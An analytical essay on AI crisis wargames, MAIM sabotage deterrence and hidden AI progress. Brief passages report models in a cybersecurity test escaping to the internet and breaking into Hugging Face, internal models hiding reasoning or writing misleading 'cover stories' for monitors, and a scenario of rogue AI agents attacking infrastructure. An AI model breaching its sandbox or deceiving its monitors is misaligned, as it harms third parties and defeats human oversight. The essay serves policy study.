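*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. The fifty players were seven current or former heads of government agencies or other principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth consisted of eleven officials. RAND's invitations favored people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so probably few of the officials who played considered such scenarios far-fetched.

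In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people in Los Angeles are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to decide how to respond, including whether to take military action against a suspected state and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

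The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond assertively to preempt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could not mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

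The players also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players also badly wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This may be the report's most useful finding about escalation, since the first days of a real attack would almost certainly involve the same uncertainty. Players also asked which machines were most at risk, whether the government could shut those down without shutting down everything, and how emergency measures would affect the economy. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they started from the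 Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories. They communicate with no one, and their motives are unknown.

All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives, partly so they could try to communicate with them. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to coordinate its response. Every group wanted backup systems for essential services, and at least some players in each group wanted plans for developing AI defenses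 while under attack.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defense. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the government needed to resolve the crisis. Neither group reached agreement.

All four groups thought cooperation with China was vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos.

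RAND's questions limit how much these answers prove. The researchers wanted to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, so a long list of missing capabilities was almost guaranteed. The scenario also withheld the culprit's identity, so players were bound to want to know it. Notetakers recorded needs implied by the discussion as well as those players stated, so part of the list is the analysts' interpretation. The disagreements are more informative because the questions didn't require them, although Smith and colleagues rarely say how many players took each side.

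The RAND researchers plan to rerun the scenario with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. These changes would improve the exercise. If players quickly and reliably learned who the attacker was but still disagreed about what to do, identifying the attacker would look less decisive than it does now.

A much smaller version of the premise has since come true. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for the AI community. They did so to achieve the test's objective. RAND's players wanted to study the psychology of a rogue agent, but a real one's motive may be as mundane as completing a test.

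### China and escalation in other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise that opens with a Chinese program to reach AGI within a year. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players disagreed about whether falling behind China or unsafe AI was the greater danger. Those most worried about China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente with Beijing. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took options that could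 destabilize a crisis with China more seriously.

Everyone at a given session had heard the same briefing, so these differences came mostly from what players already believed about AGI. The advice a real president gets might therefore depend heavily on who is in the room. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. This seems sensible, because much of the case for taking risks depended on it.

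*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 players. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended partly on where they thought the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is weak evidence of restraint, since an accident offers no obvious target for retaliation.

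The officials in the European exercises also struggled to decide what counted as a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that without agreed criteria, players spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. The players wanted governments to agree on criteria in advance. That may help, but players in the early NATO game had a procedure for each stage of a crisis and still argued about which stage they were in.

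### Nobody plays China

Most Cold War crisis games had a Red team. The descriptions of the Day After AGI exercises mention none, and every player in Robot Insurgency sits on the same American committee. The two formats also differ in how the story continues:

| | Typical Cold War crisis game | Day After AGI exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Blue and Red in separate rooms | One committee |
| Length | Three or four moves, often over several days | Two turns in two hours |
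| Options | Teams write their own moves | Players discuss courses of action from their staffs |
| What happens next | Control rules on both teams' moves | RAND has written the next turn in advance |
| Closing discussion | Teams compare what they meant with what the other side understood | Players reassess their own advice |

Because RAND writes both turns in advance, the players' advice in the first turn does not change what happens in the second. Suppose a group in Robot Insurgency blames China in the first turn and recommends sending forces toward Taiwan. A week later, it learns that AI agents were responsible. Discovering the mistake is a valuable lesson, but the players do not face a China that has spent the week mobilizing against them.

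The most important results of SIGMA and Proud Prophet came from what Red did. In SIGMA, Hanoi's players kept fighting despite Blue's bombing, and in Proud Prophet in 1983, Red answered Blue's limited nuclear strike with nuclear weapons of its own. A committee of Americans could have suspected either reaction, and Robert Johnson's study group did predict Hanoi's without a game. But a committee can dismiss such a doubt, while Blue has to respond once a Red team acts on its own view.

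The other side's reaction to a move can be surprising. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door exercise from the 2010s in which Americans and Chinese simulated a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese participants, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch an attack and harder to hit. In a one-sided exercise, the Americans could have recommended the same move without learning how the Chinese would interpret it.

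Robot Insurgency could produce a similar misunderstanding. Its players wanted China's help against the rogue agents but also wanted to deter it from taking advantage of the crisis. A Chinese team might have received a request to help lock down the world's networks on the same day that it saw American forces go on alert. Chinese systems might be under attack too, and the team might have little besides Washington's word that the agents were not American. It could reasonably suspect that the story about a rogue AI was a cover for the attack. The back channel the players wanted might help, but the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev also carried false assurances about Cuba, so a Chinese team would want proof.

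A Red team of RAND analysts would have only partly solved the problem, because it could only guess at Beijing's reactions, as the Cold War Red teams guessed at Moscow's. Swaine's exercise had Chinese participants, and an American Red team might have found the carrier's departure reassuring. Still, a player assigned to worry about China's safety will read an American message differently from the people who wrote it. This happened in RAND's European games, where Red was played by Americans and teams took diplomatic notes from the other side as signs of weakness.

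The lack of an opposing team matters much more in Two Moonshots than in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, where the opponent is an AI with unknown motives and a person playing it would have to invent them. In Two Moonshots, players debated whether to race China or seek an entente with it, and the success of either policy would depend largely on China's response. Without a China team, they never found out what China would ask for in return for an entente, or what it would do once it noticed that it was being raced.

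### The case for one committee and two hours

Senior officials seldom have time for a game with a Red team. Their session on SIGMA II-65, for example, lasted thirty minutes. Teams in RAND's North Flank Exercise had too little time to plan even over two afternoons, and teams in a two-sided game held in a single two-hour session would have less.

Proud Prophet had more than 200 participants and lasted twelve days. Even at eight hours a day each, they spent more than 19,000 participant-hours on the game, compared with about 27 for an average Day After session. Proud Prophet produced only one crisis with one ending, while RAND could hold roughly 700 sessions in the same number of participant-hours.

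Repeating an exercise with different groups helps separate one group's quirks from more general reactions. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but only two chose to discuss the public's response. The agreement on a back channel is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because every group heard nearly the same script. But a group of eleven officials and a group made up almost entirely of analysts both asked for one, so the request was probably not peculiar to one profession.

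The format also suits RAND's aim, which Girven describes as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND can find out whether the government has a list of vulnerable power stations, or knows whom to call at an AI company, without a Chinese team. It does need people who know how the government works, and a short exercise can attract more of them.

Problems arise when readers treat an exercise's scenario as a finding. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that news media treat the scenarios in AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack as evidence of the threat, and that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. The criticism would apply to anyone who cited Robot Insurgency as evidence that AI agents are likely to seize factories, since RAND wrote that into the story, but not to the finding that officials were unsure how to shut such machines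 down. The funding is another reason to keep the scenario separate from the findings. The work's donors include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long funded efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

### An AI agent as the opposing team

An AI opponent might give a short game an adversary that responds. On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran a game in which members of two House committees played Washington during a crisis over Taiwan. Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that routes cargo. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than the other side.

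The agent adapted to what the Americans did. It first attacked West Coast ports and delayed traffic for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on the companies and software that connect them. In the third move, it attacked the data that AI systems used to schedule cargo. A scripted Day After exercise could have included these attacks, but its designers would have had to choose them before seeing what the players left undefended.

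Some of the agent's success came from the rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target. An attacker who sees this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. The Americans seem to have placed their tokens first, so a much simpler program could also have exploited the gaps in their defense. CSIS says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but the game had no Chinese players to compare the agent with. The agent's attacks resembled real Chinese operations, which is unsurprising given its training.

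The token game also gave the agent little chance to misread a signal, because the Americans were allocating defenses and not trying to reassure anyone. A free-form game with an AI opponent could include such signals, but designers would then need to know why the agent escalated. League and Dawson could not say which features of their own game had kept their AI players from war, so an alarming response from an AI playing Beijing might come from its instructions or training and be poor evidence of how China would act.

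RAND could recover some of what a Red team provides without using AI. After the first turn, two or three China specialists who had not heard the discussion could read a list of the recommended measures that Beijing could see. They would write down what they thought Washington was about to do, and the facilitator would read their answer to the committee before the second turn. This would take perhaps fifteen minutes and give the players at least one chance to discover that a gesture they meant as reassuring looked like preparation for an attack.

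## Mutual vulnerability, and step-by-step pressure on a rival AI program

The Day After exercises left open how China would react to an American bid for AGI. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by three American writers, predicts that the United States and China will deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI programs, much as nuclear arsenals deterred the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons restrained players in the Cold War games largely by making it safe to wait, whereas a threat of sabotage works only if the side making it does not wait too long.

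### Why waiting was safe

A player in a Cold War game who considered a nuclear strike usually had to assume that enough enemy weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. Holding back was safe for the same reason, since a team that waited could still retaliate later. Neither side had to trust the other, as long as each believed that some of its own weapons would survive.

Whether a country's weapons could survive an attack mattered as much as whether its cities were exposed to one. If a surprise attack could destroy a country's bombers on the ground, its leaders would have a reason to launch them at the first alarm, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to attack sooner.

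The rules of the RAND mathematicians' game and Payne's game weakened the fear of retaliation, and players launched more readily in them than in the games Pauly studied. The games differed in many other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that mutual vulnerability caused much of the restraint. Mutual vulnerability did less to stop a war that had already begun, as in Proud Prophet.

### When a rival's lead might be permanent

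Suppose a government counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and permanent subordination to a rival as a loss of 40. In a Cold War crisis, its expected loss from striking first would be nearly 100. If it waits, it faces only the risk that the other side attacks anyway. If that risk is 2 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 2, so the government should wait.

Now suppose the rival has no plans to attack but is building an AI system that might give it a permanent lead. Analysts put the chance of that lead at 20 percent. Sabotage would certainly stop the project, but it has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected loss is 10 from sabotage (10 percent of 100) and 8 from waiting (20 percent of 40), so the government should still wait. A month later, the analysts raise their estimate to 30 percent. The expected loss from waiting is now 12, so the government should sabotage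 the project, even though the rival has only made progress on it since then.

The government also has to worry that sabotage may no longer work if it waits. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that the rival can reason the same way. If the rival expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success, it has a reason to attack first.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If sabotage works only half the time, its total loss rises to about 15, because the rival may still get its lead, and waiting is again better, with a loss of 12. The lead may also not last. A Lawfare article argues that new weapons have spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI should spread even faster because digital technology is easy to copy. If subordination would last only a few years, the government might count it as a loss of 10. The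 loss from waiting would then be 3, and sabotage would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to gain the lead.

### Do nuclear arsenals still protect the loser?

The political scientist James Fearon also thinks the loss would be limited, but for a different reason. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Despite its enormous advantage in warheads, the United States has not been able to overthrow the North Korean government or make it give up its nuclear weapons.

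Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about what is at stake. If China lost the AI race, it could still bid, and so could the United States.

This would change if AI made a disarming first strike possible or provided a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of components and people to perform correctly in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The target could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. Better missile defense would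 encourage rivals to deliver weapons by other means. Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo seems to be partly a response to American missile defense.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI would make a first strike safe, but weaker reasons to expect calm, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses in the same volume that a government might still attack if it wrongly feared losing its deterrent. Many of Fearon's countermeasures also take time. A country can program decoys fairly quickly but needs years to build submarines, so a sudden advance in AI could cause a dangerous period even if the arsenals eventually recovered.

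Arsenals also do not protect against an AI that escapes its developer's control. A government that feared a rival's AI would escape control would have a reason to stop the project, even if it felt completely safe from the rival itself.

### The MAIM proposal

Both fears appear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival single-handedly build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would openly bid for dominance. They call this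 balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's "mutual assured destruction".

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the default, because governments can already spy on large AI projects and damage them. Its ladder of escalation runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

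Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to make the balance safer. They say rivals should tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, build data centers away from cities, and eventually accept inspections. Rivals should also avoid fortifying their AI sites too heavily, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable.

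It is doubtful that such a balance already exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default, but says stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's program and enough ability to damage it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why no government has visibly threatened or sabotaged an AI program so far, apart from controlling chip exports. Supporters of MAIM can fairly reply that no state has yet made an obvious bid for dominance, but that also means any such balance is untested.

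In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States leads. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power, a 60 percent chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that Washington then backs down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of the first two is about 42 percent, so on these guesses China could well sabotage American AI without getting the settlement envisioned under MAIM.

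### The critics and the replies

Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM needs each side to be ready to strike first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had already listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line that an attacker had to cross and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They found that MAIM clearly met none of them.

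In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these critics are using the wrong standard. They say MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. They offer American action against Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel.

The reply clarifies what MAIM is but makes it much less appealing. If MAIM works by preemption, the long nuclear peace is poor evidence for it. Vulnerable data centers may also resemble vulnerable bombers more than vulnerable cities. According to Mazarr, a country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack. If so, a developer close to success has a reason to hurry, and its rival has a reason to strike early. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

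Critics also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, cite similar American warnings as evidence that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. But if those warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they should also deter some attacks on data centers.

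Another criticism is that a rival would have little to lose by ignoring a threat to its AI program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that the worst outcome of ignoring the threat is losing the program, which the country would also lose by giving in. MIRI concludes that a government wanting real leverage would have to threaten things other than AI, which would make war more likely.

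Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even unsuccessful deterrence would be useful. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its program, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it pressed ahead anyway, other governments would at least learn how determined it was. This is a persuasive case for making a race harder and more expensive, but these benefits fall far short of a stable balance.

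Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger argument when they say that many of the dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government might attack a rival's project even if no one had named the practice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly finds that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an open race. But it expects any MAIM-like arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM needs to last only some years, until governments can verify what their rivals are doing.

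### Resilience as the alternative

Two RAND proposals from 2026 are based on a different lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI industries hard to cripple by dispersing, hardening and hiding important sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with new defenses against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

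These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI sites remaining exposed. The two sides disagree because they expect the technology to develop differently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. In the invented calculation, waiting would then become worse only slowly, and might never become worse than attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite once AI systems can do AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in power.

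If Mazarr is right, MAIM risks war to prevent something that was not going to happen. If he is wrong, resilience protects the leading program along with everyone else's and may make rivals more desperate. A government that hides and fortifies its data centers also looks like it is preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr concedes that promises alone can't calm these fears between countries that trust each other so little, and he gives more weight to evidence that neither government yet expects a sudden, decisive loss.

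Resilience also reproduces only part of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A data center that survives an attack can keep running, but it can't retaliate as a surviving submarine can. Deterrence would still depend on nuclear arsenals, which is a reason to prioritize protecting them and their control systems over protecting data centers.

### Small steps against an AI program

MAIM's ladder is a form of gradual escalation, which failed against Hanoi, but an AI program is a better target in at least one respect. North Vietnam could fight without its few factories, whereas training the most advanced models requires large numbers of scarce chips, so losing a third of them would set a developer back immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the biggest data centers are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, and that a major power could block the supply of the best chips for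 months or years.

The demand could also be easier to accept than Washington's demand that Hanoi abandon the goal it was fighting for. A government could ask a rival to slow its AI program and offer to slow its own. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on itself in return. Such an offer would give the rival a way to back down without losing face, which neither side provided in RAND's European games.

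Small steps could also make the threat more believable. Washington might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff, but a few early acts of sabotage would make the warning harder to dismiss. RAND's Blue teams hoped for the same effect from small steps, but Red matched their moves.

The main weakness of sabotage is that it mostly just delays a rival's program. According to MIRI, if someone corrupts a model in training, developers can go back to an earlier saved version. They can keep copies of the weights in several places, and researchers still know what they have learned. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined country to rebuild its data centers, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

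Tabletop exercises provide a little more evidence. MIRI's author had often seen American and Chinese players sabotage each other's AI projects, including in the AI 2027 exercise. Sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped them. The author calls this a limited sample, and the result may also reflect the umpires' beliefs about how much damage an attack would do.

A delay can still be valuable, but repeated sabotage may only slow a rival down. Suppose a rival is twelve months from its goal, and sabotage sets it back by one month every two months. It still makes one month of net progress in every two, so it finishes in 22 months instead of 12. It will finish sooner if it uses the pauses to protect its sites, as Hanoi's players used theirs to build up air defenses. A single large attack would give the rival less time to prepare, but it would also be much more likely to start a war.

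Pressure might even speed the program up. The rival's leaders would learn from an attack that their adversary considers AI decisive. If they had left the work to private companies, they might move chips from commercial services to one national project. MIRI notes that both governments could see superintelligence as the only route to lasting security, in which case a delay would not persuade either to stop.

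Unlike Hanoi, a rival could also respond in kind. If both countries sabotaged each other equally, both programs would slow down and the leader would keep its lead. A country that started the sabotage because it feared falling behind would have gained time but not a better position, and it would be tempted to escalate another step, as Blue was in RAND's European games.

Gradual pressure would probably hurt an AI program more than bombing hurt Hanoi's war effort, but it seems no more likely to make a government abandon a goal it considers vital. It is more likely to work if it begins early and aims at an agreement. MIRI recommends drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, well before anyone is close to superintelligence. A rival would then have more time to negotiate and less reason to think that one last effort would let it escape the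 pressure. But governments would have to restrict AI while its benefits were still growing and the danger was still in dispute.

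## Visible forces, hidden AI progress and the missing thresholds

MIRI's proposal to draw a line at large concentrations of advanced chips depends on governments being able to see when a rival reaches it. Cold War players could usually see a threatening move coming, because armies, fleets and missile sites are large and take time to prepare. An AI program can make its most important advances without any visible change to its buildings. AI development also has no line as clear as the firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons.

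### Tanks, ships and launch sites

A government that mobilizes a division has to call up reservists, load trains and move fuel. Its rival can see this, and the expense makes the move more convincing than a diplomatic note. In games about Berlin, players sent troops down the autobahn with orders to keep moving, clear any obstacles and return fire. A veteran of the games told WGBH that Kennedy had once done much the same. Such a convoy could reinforce the garrison in West Berlin, and it also showed Moscow how much risk Washington would accept to keep the road open.

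The real crisis over Cuba worked in a similar way. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites before the missiles were ready to fire. After Kennedy announced the blockade, Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned around, and Washington knew within two days.

Even then, much about Soviet forces stayed hidden. Kennedy's advisers did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, American officials had feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful.

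Players in the games often saw less than real leaders would have, because Control screened their messages and held back information. According to Averch and Lavin, teams in the Central Front Exercise could plan covert moves they wanted the other side to discover. In Proud Prophet, Red hid its preparations for war from Blue.

The veteran who spoke to WGBH said that Control also gave teams a lot of false information about each other, hoping to provoke them into more aggressive moves. This rarely worked, partly because the players assumed that Soviet leaders were as cautious as they were.

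AI therefore differs from the Cold War only in that much more stays hidden. A player who heard nothing about Soviet troops could reasonably assume they were in their barracks, but an official can't take a lack of news about a Chinese AI laboratory to mean that it is idle.

### What outsiders can see of an AI program

Satellite images can show a data center under construction, including the power lines and cooling equipment that indicate its size. Trade records provide clues about chip purchases, and anyone can test a released model or read a published result. A rival can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a developer has. It is much harder to learn what training methods the developer uses, what its unreleased models can do, or how much of its research is now done by AI. Two developers with the same number of chips could have very different AI capabilities.

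By late 2026 this gap had become important. *Scoop*, a November Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders had seen some of that power because the companies chose to show it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A rival can infer a lower bound on a model's abilities from a published proof, but not an upper bound.

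The developers can't see everything either. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A Cold War government knew how many missiles it had and roughly what they could do, but an AI company might be wrong when it honestly tells a rival government that its model lacks some ability.

Cryptography provides a sharper example. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the American government. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates they found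 the weaknesses.

According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies and the government had been discussing this progress privately since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was alarmed. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government therefore knew for months about an advance that any foreign intelligence service would want to know about but that no satellite could have photographed.

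A spy might still have found out about hidden progress. American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and a foreign agent could talk to the kind of employees who talked to reporters. But it is hard to judge the size of a lead from secondhand reports. An analyst who hears that a model is "far more powerful" cannot tell whether its developer is three months or three years ahead.

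The eventual public warning was also ambiguous. On December 2 the NSA advised organizations to switch to the newer codes immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. A government would issue such a warning if it feared that others would soon find the same weaknesses, but also if it had learned to read its rivals' messages and wanted to protect its own. Beijing would have trouble telling which was true, just as the Chinese participants in Swaine's exercise could not tell that the American carrier was leaving to reassure them.

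### Twenty-nine players and a rival's military AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment from early 2023 on how officials behave when they don't know how good a rival's AI is. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They all played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State.

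CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same goals. One group also learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew only that Purple had such systems. Nobody played Purple, whose moves followed a script that grew more violent each round whatever the players did:

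1. In the opening crisis, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure.
2. Purple then fired about forty cruise missiles at two bases in Orange. Half got through, and the attack killed four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's network of sensors, computers and weapons they wanted to hit.
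3. Purple struck Green's own satellites, warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. Players chose another military response.

In the first round, the informed and less informed groups both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and CSIS found no significant difference in how forceful they were. The less informed players did seem to probe more. On a six-point scale of escalation, 60 percent of their choices were at level three, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's. The informed players used the mildest signals more often because they expected Purple's systems to detect them.

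A gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred. But this calculation treats each player's three choices as independent, and it picks out one level of the scale after the results were in. (The published figures also imply about 77 choices, although 29 players with three choices each should have made 87.)

The one significant difference came in the third round. The informed players chose limited strikes and talked about signaling to Purple's leaders and their algorithms. The less informed players hit harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that escalating would end the fighting. RAND's Blue teams had hoped their large jumps would do the same.

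This is suggestive but not strong evidence that not knowing a rival's abilities matters most once the shooting has started. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups, and even if ignorance had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent tests looked significant. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have moved several answers, and the 29 decisions may reflect only a few group conversations.

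The informed group also seems to have learned that the two sides' AI was roughly equal. Its restraint could therefore have come from that reassuring news rather than from simply having intelligence. A third group, told that Purple was well ahead, would help separate these effects. CSIS also called for more players, more levels of AI ability and more participants from outside the United States. The experiment dealt with AI that helps armies process information, and players might react differently to a rival close to AGI.

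Whatever the statistics show, the discussions revealed a problem with surveillance. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to find out what Purple was doing. Players worried that Purple would see this as preparation for an attack, but decided the information was worth the risk. Looking inside an AI program would be more provocative still, because a hacker who can copy files from a laboratory's computers may also be able to corrupt them, and the laboratory may not be able to tell which the hacker intends.

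### Why some lines hold

In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a war stays limited when both sides expect to stop at the same place, and that their reasons for expecting this can have nothing to do with how much damage a weapon does. Many strategists argued that a small nuclear shell was just another form of artillery and deserved no special treatment. Schelling accepted that the physical difference was shrinking but thought they were wrong to rest their case on it.

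Borders work the same way. The land a hundred miles north of the Iranian-Soviet border is much like the land a hundred miles south. But if Western troops crossed that border, Soviet leaders would have no obvious place to expect them to stop. Letting the troops go ten miles would suggest that they could go twenty. Both sides therefore have a reason to treat the border as a limit, even if they dislike where it runs.

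Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They may specify the size of the weapons, the targets, the number of weapons or anything else. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match each other much more often than people who chose careful compromises. The test shows what it takes for two sides to settle on a limit without discussing it, but Schelling did not claim that it proved which limits would hold in a war.

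He later made the point in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "No nuclears" is unambiguous, but if a government allows itself ten nuclear weapons, why not eleven? If it may bomb airfields, why not bridges?

On this theory, a good threshold is simple, both sides can see when someone crosses it, and each knows the other recognizes it. People can also strengthen or weaken a threshold. Schelling thought even long discussion of a nuclear test ban would help set nuclear weapons apart, while routinely using nuclear explosives to move earth would make them seem ordinary. He expected the limit on nuclear use to lose most of its force after a single use in war, which is roughly what happened once Blue crossed the firebreak in Proud Prophet.

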